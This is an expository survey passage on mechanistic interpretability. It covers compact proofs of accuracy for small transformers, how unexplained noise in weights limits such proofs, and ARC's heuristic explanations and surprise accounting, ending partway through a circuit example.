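The local learning coefficient depends only on a network and its data, so its value is the same whether or not anyone understands how the network works. Gross and colleagues propose a test of the explanation. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input, and a better explanation should make the proof shorter or the guarantee stronger.

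### From an explanation to a proof

Each theorem states that a particular network's accuracy on inputs from a given distribution is at least b. The proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network gives the bound b for that network, and a record of the run becomes part of the proof. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

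Two ways of proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. Running it on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long. Stating that accuracy is never below zero is a very short proof, but the bound is useless. An explanation has to lead to a proof that is much shorter than the exhaustive one and still guarantees a useful level of accuracy.

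Because the argument has to hold for any weights, a mistaken explanation can't make the theorem false. Researchers can use an explanation to decide which inputs to group together, but they have to allow for everything it leaves out. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts of the network it treats as unimportant and measuring how much performance drops. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, setting the unexplained parts to whatever values would hurt performance most.

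Suppose an explanation implies that, on some input, the right answer scores at least 10 points higher than any other answer, and the unexplained parts can change any answer's score by at most 4. In the worst case the right answer loses 4 points and another answer gains 4, so the right answer still scores highest and the input counts toward the bound. If the unexplained parts could change a score by as much as 6, the input would count as wrong, even if this worst case never occurs in the real network.

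### How the network finds the largest number

The test case is the miniature transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues trained each of the 151 versions on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible inputs. The network has one attention head and 32 activations at each position. Its scores for the 64 possible answers are the sum of two contributions. One comes from the attention head, which weights the four numbers by how much the last position attends to each and converts the result into scores. The other goes directly from the last number to the scores.

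The attention given to a number depends almost entirely on its size, and hardly at all on which number comes last or how the others are ordered. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the four numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention, and if they are 40, 38, 38 and 38, it gets about 80%. The network then copies the number it attends to by giving it the highest score. This copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small. The direct contribution is minor. Removing the effect of position on attention left the average accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93% compared with 99.92%.

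### What each insight saves

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The main ones, with their average bounds, are:

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The output is a weighted average, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention grows with a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
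| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | The attention scores follow a single pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path simplified | The direct path also has a simple pattern | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, fewest matrix products | Cheap bounds on what the simple patterns miss | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

**Brute force** runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences.

**The cubic proof** uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. The average is worst when all the weight goes to the most harmful items, so the hardest sequences contain few different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. To cover 40, 12, 25, 7, for example, it is enough to check sequences that end in 7, contain 40 and use at most one other number, either 12 or 25. There are only about 87,000 ways to choose the largest number, the last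 number and one other. Since order hardly matters, they assume the least favorable order instead of checking every one. The work grows with the cube of the number of tokens, which gives the proof its name.

The sub-cubic proof has to avoid checking every set of three numbers. Numbers well below the largest get little attention whatever they are, so a single worst-case check can cover all of them. However, the proof then has to count as wrong any sequence in which another number is too close to the largest. This substantially lowers the accuracy it can guarantee, because about 6% of sequences contain a number exactly one below the largest, and about 28% contain one between one and five below it.

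Another trick doubles the accuracy bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a proof has to find the smallest value of f + g, where both depend on y. If f is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, and g is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, the sum is always 10, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0. If g depends on little besides y, the prover can move g's average at each y into f before minimizing and recover the 10. The prover uses the explanation of the network to identify which quantities barely vary. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

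The simplified proofs replace tables of numbers with patterns. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with one row for each possible last number. The strongest pattern in this table is about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues keep that pattern and bound the rest. A standard bound on the size of the rest gives a guarantee of 28.4%, while a bound on the differences within each row gives 67.5%, because adding the same amount to every score in a row has no effect. For the direct path, the standard bound lowers the guarantee to 0.0003%, or about 57 of 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat one number four times, since there are 64 of those and the network copies the smallest few unreliably.

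Understanding this particular network accounts for only part of the saving. The brute-force estimate of 2⁴⁷ operations comes to about 8 million per sequence, which looks high for a network with 8,320 weights. Someone who knew only the network's layout could calculate the score tables once and look up their entries for each sequence. That would take roughly 2³³ operations and still give the exact accuracy. The cubic proof is four million times shorter than the published brute-force estimate, but only a few hundred times shorter than this method. Proof lengths are therefore easier to interpret when the programs are equally well optimized.

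The savings grow quickly as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks to pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, some with a larger range of numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

Gross and colleagues prove their theorems for exact real numbers, but the computer runs use rounded ones, and they leave that difference to future work. Proof length doesn't count the work of finding the explanation, which took people far longer than it took a computer to check the proof. Gross and colleagues report that the proofs didn't give them any qualitatively new insight into the network.

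### Unexplained dimensions

To test whether shorter proofs use more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a separate measure of understanding. They used unexplained dimensionality, the number of values that a proof must take directly from the network because the explanation doesn't determine them. They treated each unexplained component as a table and counted its entries, so a component that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers has 128 unexplained dimensions.

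Brute force treats the whole network as one table with 64⁴ inputs and 64 scores for each, or 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic proof uses five smaller tables with 12,800 dimensions in total, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs have between 2¹² and 2¹³ dimensions.

Across all the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, and Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive. But nearly all of it comes from the large drops in both measures from brute force to cubic proofs and from cubic to sub-cubic ones. Among the sub-cubic proofs, a proof with fewer unexplained dimensions can be longer. Simplifying the attention scores, for example, lowers the dimensions from 2¹³ to 2¹² but raises the number of operations from 2²¹ to 2²². The published figures are rounded to powers of two, so differences this small may be mostly rounding. Some correlation is also expected, because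 a proof that has to look at fewer numbers will usually need fewer operations.

By this measure, the cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than the network has weights (about 2¹³), and the best sub-cubic proofs leave about half as many. That is a modest reduction for a network whose behavior can be described in one line. Part of the reason is that Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying step without multiplying out its matrices. They think this is because they don't understand how the weights do the copying, though they can see that it happens.

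### Faithful explanations and tighter bounds

The sub-cubic proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern allow a cleaner test. Their length is the same for all 151 networks, but the pattern fits some networks better than others, so any difference in the bound comes from how well the explanation fits. Gross and colleagues compared the bound with the ratio of the strongest pattern to the next strongest. In the proof type with the clearest trend, networks with a higher ratio had tighter bounds, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation. A network one standard deviation above the mean ratio had a bound about 2.6 points higher. The trend also appeared with longer inputs, where the ratio accounted for between 22% and 42% of the variation.

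Across different proof types, by contrast, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. A proof that uses more understanding compresses the network more, and compression loses accuracy unless the explanation is exact. A low bound is therefore a sign of poor understanding only if the proofs being compared have similar lengths.

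### Modular addition

The largest-of-four network has only attention, but most of the weights in ordinary transformers are in the layers of neurons between attention layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with such a layer. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular addition turn each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, which wrap around as remainders do. The network does this at a few frequencies k and scores each possible answer c by roughly cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is right. But nobody had explained how the layer of 512 neurons produces that cosine, and researchers had only confirmed that it does by running the layer on every input.

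Yip and colleagues found that the neurons compute an area. Each neuron has its own offset φ, and it applies ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. With a continuous range of neurons, one for each φ from −π to π, their total contribution would be

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The real network has finitely many neurons, so each one acts like a rectangle in an approximation of the integral. The weights support this account, since each neuron's output offset is almost exactly twice its input offset, as the formula requires, and the offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

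This means the explanation can be checked by bounding the error of an approximate integral. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, which limits the error of each narrow rectangle, and the resulting bound on the total error covers every input at once. Checking the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes roughly 230 million multiplications, while a method whose step count is proportional to the number of weights takes roughly 69,000 steps.

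The proved error bound was between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the result at the four frequencies the network uses, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The same formula would give a bound of about 20% for evenly spaced neurons with equal weights, so much of the looseness seems to come from the uneven rectangles. Yip and colleagues couldn't find a computationally efficient way to account for neighboring errors that cancel. Every neuron fit the pattern in 100 of the 151 networks they trained, and all but a few neurons did in another 27.

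These bounds measure how well the neurons approximate a formula, which is a weaker result than a guaranteed accuracy for the network. But the work did explain why the scores fit a simpler formula better than the one the network was supposed to use, which had puzzled researchers. The expected formula predicts very weak scores for some pairs of numbers. Each neuron also has a second, fainter frequency, twice the main one, which makes up for the weakness on those pairs.

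### Group operations

Compact proofs can also help settle disputes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi motivate their list of virtues with two contradictory explanations of networks that learn to combine elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the result of doing one after the other. Some researchers argued that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. Others argued that each neuron responds to whole classes of rearrangements, called cosets, and narrows down the answer by elimination.

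In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier explanations described real properties of the neurons, but neither explained how the neurons combine. In their account, the weights contain a small set of vectors, and each rearrangement only permutes the vectors within that set. The score of a candidate answer therefore depends only on how it differs from the right one, not on which pair of inputs the network received.

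They turned this into a proof in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next best in the idealized network.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones on each pair of inputs.
4. Count the pairs where the lead is larger than that distance.

Because of the symmetry, the second step needs only one run of the idealized network. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs.

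This is only three times faster, though the advantage would grow with the size of the group. Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks they trained. For about half, the method guaranteed nothing, and these failures showed them which networks they didn't understand. When they examined those networks, they found that many departed from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons varied, and others lacked some of the neurons that the calculation needs. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average bound was 91.7%.

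A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues note that they translated the explanation into a proof informally and may have made overly pessimistic assumptions. A loose bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one.

Wu and colleagues contrast this with the usual method of changing parts of a network and watching the effect. Supporters of the coset explanation had used that method and got results consistent with their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets, and the results went in the same direction.

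*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealized designs for modular addition reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. This supports the idea that the algorithm works, but guaranteeing anything about a trained network also requires a bound on how far it is from the idealized one.

### Larger networks

People wrote all these proofs by hand, each for one task and one design. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose entries are shared across several layers. The method follows the dictionary's approximation through the network and bounds the new error at each layer, but existing error can also grow as it passes through.

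The researchers tried this on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. They obtained useful bounds for single layers of neurons but none for the whole model. Their bound assumes that one dictionary entry dominates each neuron's input on each token, and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant entry supplies only 30% of the input on average. Training with a penalty on the rest raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction loss. For now, they consider this percentage, which measures how much entries interact, more useful than the proofs. A crosscoder lists a network's concepts but not how they combine, so it was unlikely to explain the network on its own.

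Other recent work proves narrower claims about larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, on a specified set of 1,280 prompts. To make the proof possible, the paper first removes the model's normalization steps and replaces some of its attention heads with short programs, so the theorem is about a modified model.

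Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far a sparse dictionary can differ from the layer it stands in for, across every version of a sentence made by swapping words for synonyms. In GPT-2, both the limit and the largest difference they found grew in later layers, so the dictionaries do fit less well there. Retraining one dictionary with the proof in mind tightened its limit by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active entries would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. They suspect that this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

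Neither of these scores an explanation by the length of its proof. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and later work on circuits with guarantees are still limited to small models because they are hard to scale. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds from them for much larger models.

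### Shorter proofs in mathematics

ARC, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, sees a parallel with a common intuition among mathematicians that shorter proofs offer more insight. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in order takes 99 steps. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, which also shows why the sum is 5,050. The cubic proof similarly uses the structure of a weighted average to avoid checking most sequences.

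Both ways of adding the numbers prove the same fact, but every proof in the table that is shorter than brute force proves a weaker one. The mathematicians' intuition applies directly only when two proofs reach the same bound. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% in 2²⁵ operations and the sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% in 2²¹, and the method gives no way to weigh the lower guarantee against the sixteenfold reduction in length. It can rank one explanation above another only when the first gives a tighter bound at the same length, or a shorter proof of the same bound.

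Mathematicians don't always find a shorter proof more enlightening. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. In the 1990s other mathematicians reduced the list to 633. The newer proof is easier to check, but it is still a long list of cases, and few people would say that its explanation of the theorem improved in proportion to the reduction.

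## Noise in the weights that no short description captures

The shorter proofs for the largest-of-four network guarantee less, mainly because they have to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. After researchers describe every pattern they can find in a trained network's weights, random-looking numbers remain, and listing them can take almost as many bits as listing the weights.

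Suppose a weight matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and each weight takes 8 bits, or 8 million bits in total. A rank-one pattern that accounts for 90% of the variance can be written as 2,000 numbers, or 16,000 bits. After subtracting the pattern, what remains of each weight is typically about a third as large as the original and takes about 6.3 bits at the same precision. The total is still around 6.4 million bits, only a fifth less than before.

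### Splitting a string into pattern and noise

In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide the information in a string into a pattern and a random remainder. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out what it implies. A sender describes a string x by naming a set S that contains it, which takes K(S) bits, and then giving x's position in the set, which takes log₂|S| bits. The structure function

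h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

is the fewest bits the position can take when the description of the set has at most α bits.

Take a string of 1,000 bits that someone made by tossing a coin 500 times and writing each result twice. With made-up but plausible lengths for the descriptions, the sender's options include:

| Set | Bits to describe the set | Bits to give the position | Total |
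|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| All strings of doubled bits | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Doubled strings that start with the right 100 tosses | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Only this string | 550 | 0 | 550 |

After the second row, each extra bit used to describe the set shortens the description of the string's position by exactly one bit, because the extra bit only copies a coin toss. Of the sets that reach the minimum total, the second has the shortest description. The 50 bits of that description are the meaningful information in the string, and the other 500 are noise. Koppel's 1988 definition of sophistication, quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), similarly counts only the bits that describe a string's structure, so a random string has high complexity and low sophistication.

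Sophistication also depends on how far the total may exceed the minimum, a problem that *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) examines. If the total could exceed the minimum by 470 bits, the first row would qualify, and the sophistication of the doubled string would drop from 50 to 20.

### Does an explanation have to cover the noise?

For a network, S could be the set of all weight settings that share the pattern researchers have found. The explanation would add that the actual weights are a typical member of that set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that a typical member has every simple property that nearly all members have. If nearly every setting in the set picks the largest number correctly, so does this network, and nobody needs the leftover digits. ("Nearly every" is demanding here. If the property takes 100 bits to state, at most about one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ can lack it.)

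On this view, a complete explanation needs only one sentence about the noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain over a slow connection. The sender can send only the fact that it is raining, and the receiver can place the drops at random.

Nobody can confirm that the leftover weights are typical. Finding a pattern in them would prove that they aren't, but there may be a pattern that nobody has found. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that it is even harder to measure how typical a string is of the best set whose description has at most a given length, because no algorithm can steadily approach that number from above or from below. Such a set may also have no short description. Antunes and Fortnow (2009), in *Sophistication Revisited*, prove that some strings have the maximum possible sophistication, so they are nearly all structure. According to *From Entropy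 to Epiplexity* (2026), nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them, because no proof can establish a sophistication above a certain constant.

Kolmogorov's definition also sets no limit on computing time. A short script and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero's weights, so by this definition they contain almost no noise. The leftover digits count as noise only if there isn't enough computing time to rerun the training. A useful version of sophistication for networks therefore needs a time limit, like the one on K^t, and the split between pattern and noise will depend on that limit.

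### How small errors add up

Because a proof has to allow for the least favorable leftover weights instead of typical ones, tiny errors can look enormous.

Suppose a network adds up 1,024 numbers and an approximation gets each one wrong by d. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is wrong by 1,024d. If their signs are independent, the total is usually wrong by about √1,024 × d = 32d, and by more than 160d less than one time in a million. The worst case is therefore 32 times the usual one, and this ratio multiplies when each layer passes its result to another that does the same. After four layers it is 32⁴, or about a million.

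In the largest-of-four network, the table of attention scores is the product of four smaller matrices. A matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The strongest pattern in the score table has a singular value of about 7,800, and the next has about 13. Gross and colleagues handled the strongest patterns in each factor exactly, which left only the product of the four remainders. In the network they examined most closely, this product changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Raising an input number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the leftover product has little effect on the scores.

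Finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices, which is the work that the shorter proofs are supposed to avoid. The cheaper methods give much larger limits:

| How the limit is calculated | Limit | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftovers | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some, then bound differences within rows | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
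| Bound differences within rows, one factor at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The limit of 43 would be accurate only if each factor most strongly stretched the direction that the previous factor had stretched most. This is very unlikely because, according to Gross and colleagues, the leftover factors look like noise, but the proof has to allow for it.

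With a limit of 97, a proof can't show that the larger of two numbers gets more attention unless they are at least 14 apart. Only about 40% of sequences have a gap that wide below their largest number, and the proof guarantees 29% accuracy. The limit of 5.7 raises the guarantee to 64%. With a limit of 2,732 the proof is worthless, because the required gap is wider than 63, the largest number.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, understanding a network better won't always make proofs about it shorter. They suggest accepting guarantees about the typical case instead. ARC's heuristic explanations try to provide these by assuming independence until someone finds a pattern.

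### What sparse dictionaries leave out

Descriptions of activations also leave a remainder. As sparse dictionaries grow, their reconstruction error seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for patterns in that error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using 329 dictionaries for two Gemma models and a Llama model. A linear map from the original activations to the error explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance on held-out activations, and about half in a typical case. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance. Large dictionaries also had high error on the same tokens as small ones.

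This is weaker evidence of a pattern than it may seem. Suppose the dictionary leaves out some directions in the activations that carry only random noise. The error is then all noise, yet a linear map can predict it perfectly by copying those directions from the activations.

The part that the linear map can't predict is harder to remove. As the dictionaries grew with the number of active entries fixed, this part stayed about the same size in the middle layers. If that continues, larger dictionaries of this kind will never eliminate it. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its entries were about 5 points less interpretable. These differences are small and come from one starting dictionary. A better method of choosing the active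 entries reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part.

Both parts of the error raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless. Some of the error comes from dictionaries spreading their entries over too many subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries only on clinical text. These left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. So the general-purpose dictionaries had missed some patterns that a dictionary can represent.

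Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show which description is right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations vary along a single direction, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct them with no error. The entries of two such dictionaries can be almost perpendicular to each other.

### Random starting weights and interference

Training starts from random weights, and some of that randomness may survive. Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of a purely random matrix, so researchers can check which patterns in a trained matrix are stronger or weaker than chance would produce. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) ran this check on BERT, Pythia and Llama models in *Small Singular Values Matter*. The matrices that determine what each position looks for with attention had many patterns outside the random range, while the matrices that write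 out the results of attention stayed close to it. If training had barely changed such a matrix, the random seed would be enough to describe most of it.

Staats and colleagues then removed patterns from Pythia a tenth at a time. In the matrices leading into and out of the layers of neurons, removing the weakest tenth did more damage than removing some of the stronger tenths. If the weakest patterns were only noise, removing them should have done the least damage.

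They compared removing the weakest patterns from BERT before and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task, here answering yes-or-no questions). Removing them before fine-tuning made no measurable difference to the final accuracy, while removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on weak patterns, which is plausible. But the comparison doesn't show that the patterns were useless before fine-tuning, because the network that lost them first could have used the fine-tuning to repair the damage.

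Interference can also look like noise. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions has to use overlapping directions. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. If 65 concepts are equally active and the overlaps are independent, the reading for an absent concept will typically be about 0.29 times the strength of a present one. If all the overlaps added up instead of partly cancelling, it would be 2.3 times. Anyone who knows the directions and the active concepts can calculate this interference, so it isn't random. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives how the error in recovering the true concepts depends on these overlaps.

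### Telling noise from undiscovered structure

The part of the weights that a short description leaves out could be safe to ignore, contain patterns nobody has found yet, or be part of how the network works. There is evidence for all three, probably because the leftover part is a mixture of them.

Some of this noise seems safe to ignore. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an ordinary dictionary that used 593 entries around one direction that varied a lot. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two, and altering that direction after the first token barely changed the output. But noise that is harmless on average may still matter on rare inputs. In the VPD experiments, a search for damaging combinations of supposedly unused parts made a language model perform far worse than guessing.

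Other unexplained remainders turned out to be patterns, as with the clinical dictionaries. In the modular addition networks, the faint second frequency in each neuron makes up for the weakness of the first, though it looks like a small error at first. Interference is the clearest example of noise that is part of how a network works, since a network can't represent so many concepts without it.

Researchers could help tell these cases apart by measuring the loss after removing the remainder, and again after replacing it with random numbers that have the same overall statistics.

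| Removing it | Replacing it with fresh noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | It is safe to ignore on the inputs tested |
| Harm | No harm | Its statistics matter, but its exact values don't |
| Harm | Harm | Its exact values matter |

In the last case, researchers could check whether the known concepts and their overlaps predict the remainder. If they do, the remainder is interference. If a better dictionary or decomposition shrinks the remainder, it contained undiscovered patterns.

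The result depends on what counts as fresh noise of the same kind. Engels and colleagues describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee in which dictionary errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. The effect disappeared in later experiments, when other researchers made the random changes along the difference between two real activations. In Kolmogorov's terms, the dictionary errors were unusual among random changes of the same size but ordinary among changes along such differences.

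The largest-of-four network would be a good test case because it is small enough to run on every sequence. Researchers could keep the strongest patterns in each factor, redraw the leftovers many times and record the accuracy each time. The leftovers are so small that the accuracy would probably barely change. That would be good evidence that their exact values don't matter, though it wouldn't produce a shorter proof.

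## Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A proof has to allow for the worst case, so it can't assume that the leftover weights are typical. ARC therefore thinks that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. The underlying problem is that the absence of structure is hard to prove, even in simple cases. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common, but nobody had proved this when ARC made its argument in 2024.

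ARC instead assumes that there is no structure until someone points some out, and makes its best guess from the structure found so far. It calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. The estimate can change when someone finds more structure, so confidence in it has to come from a thorough search.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. Suppose they find that one curve-detecting neuron connects strongly to a later one. They conclude that the later neuron gets its information from the earlier one, without proving that no third neuron cancels the signal. They would change their minds if someone found such a neuron.

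### Presuming independence

The usual way to assume an absence of structure is to treat two things as unrelated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the rule for events and for quantities. Someone who has estimates for P(A) and P(B), but knows nothing about how A and B are related, should estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

and likewise E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y] for the averages of two quantities. Anyone who later notices a connection should revise the estimate.

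Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million predicts about 6,250 pairs. However, the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x + 2 is also divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the chance. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 8,250 pairs, compared with the actual number of 8,169.

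The same reasoning fails for primes that differ by 1. It predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1, but 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability in such an argument accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection, so the argument can assign probability 1 to a false conclusion.

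*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) gives a case where the presumption of independence is wrong by many orders of magnitude. (Gabriel Wu was a visiting researcher at ARC and did not lead the work on group operations.) A completed Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, each of which must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. Nine random digits from 1 to 9 are all different about once in 1,070 tries. If the 27 conditions are treated as independent, the estimated number of valid grids is 0.00003. If each box is filled correctly first and the 18 row and column conditions are then treated as independent, the estimate is about 15,000. The true number is about 6.7 × 10²¹.

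Both estimates treat the three rows that run through each set of three boxes as independent constraints, but if the boxes and two of the rows are right, the third row must be right too. Counting each group of three rows or three columns exactly, and presuming independence only between the six groups, gives 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.3% of the true count. So the presumption of independence can work very well, but only after someone has found the connections that matter.

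Researchers have no fixed procedure for deciding which connections to track. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a general estimator should have, such as respecting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments and giving the same answer whatever order the arguments come in. They knew of no estimator with all six. In 2025, Wu reported that researchers still lacked even a satisfactory list of requirements. Heuristic explanations therefore rely on judgment in a way that formal proofs don't.

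### Estimating accuracy instead of proving it

ARC illustrated the advantage of heuristic explanations over proof with an estimate from Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. ARC describes the network as the one that Gross and colleagues studied. The two networks have the same design, but Wu's takes ten numbers instead of four, all different and between 1 and 64. Wu also estimates the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, instead of how often its top answer is right.

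For each possible largest number, the method works through the network in four steps:

1. It finds the range of attention scores that the largest number and the other numbers receive.
2. It converts these scores into shares of attention.
3. It uses the shares to find the range of scores for each possible answer.
4. It converts those scores into the probability of the right answer.

At each step the program stores a distribution as ten numbers, which are the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To add two quantities, it treats them as independent, computes all 100 pairwise sums, sorts them and averages them in groups of ten. This is an approximation because, for example, the shares of attention must add up to 1 and so can't be independent. A proof would have to bound the resulting error, but an estimate can ignore it until someone shows that it matters.

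The estimate was 99.992%, and the measured value was 99.990%. For the four-number networks, the cubic proof guaranteed 95.3% when the true accuracy was 99.92%, and the best sub-cubic proof guaranteed 70.2%. The estimate is much closer to the true value than the bounds from any of the short proofs, but it comes with no guarantee and is for a different network.

This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a guess of 100% would have been off by only 0.01 points. Wu ran a harder test by adding random noise to every weight and estimating the performance of 100 such copies. The estimates were about 2.5 points too high on average, and storing more than ten numbers per distribution lowered them. Wu did not adjust the method to fit these results, which makes them more trustworthy.

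### Adding up surprise

Someone could also estimate this network's performance well by running it on 10,000 sequences, and would learn nothing about how it works. ARC wants a score that depends on how much an estimate explains. It uses the rule

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, which is also its length in an ideal code. Researchers measure the surprise of the explanation by counting how often it "just worked out" for no apparent reason. If an explanation depends on two weights having opposite signs, and opposite and matching signs were equally likely, that adds 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the network's performance still is for someone who accepts the explanation.

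These two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Because both are in bits, researchers can add them, whereas Gross and colleagues had no way to weigh a proof sixteen times shorter against a guarantee 25 points lower. The sum resembles the length of a two-part code, but a two-part code counts the whole text of the message, while ARC's rule counts only facts that could have turned out otherwise. A step that is valid for any weights adds nothing to the total, however long it takes to write down.

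ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them in pairs through seven gates, arranged in layers of four, two and one. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of surprise.

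The final gate is an OR, and an OR of two unrelated inputs is TRUE three times out of four. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

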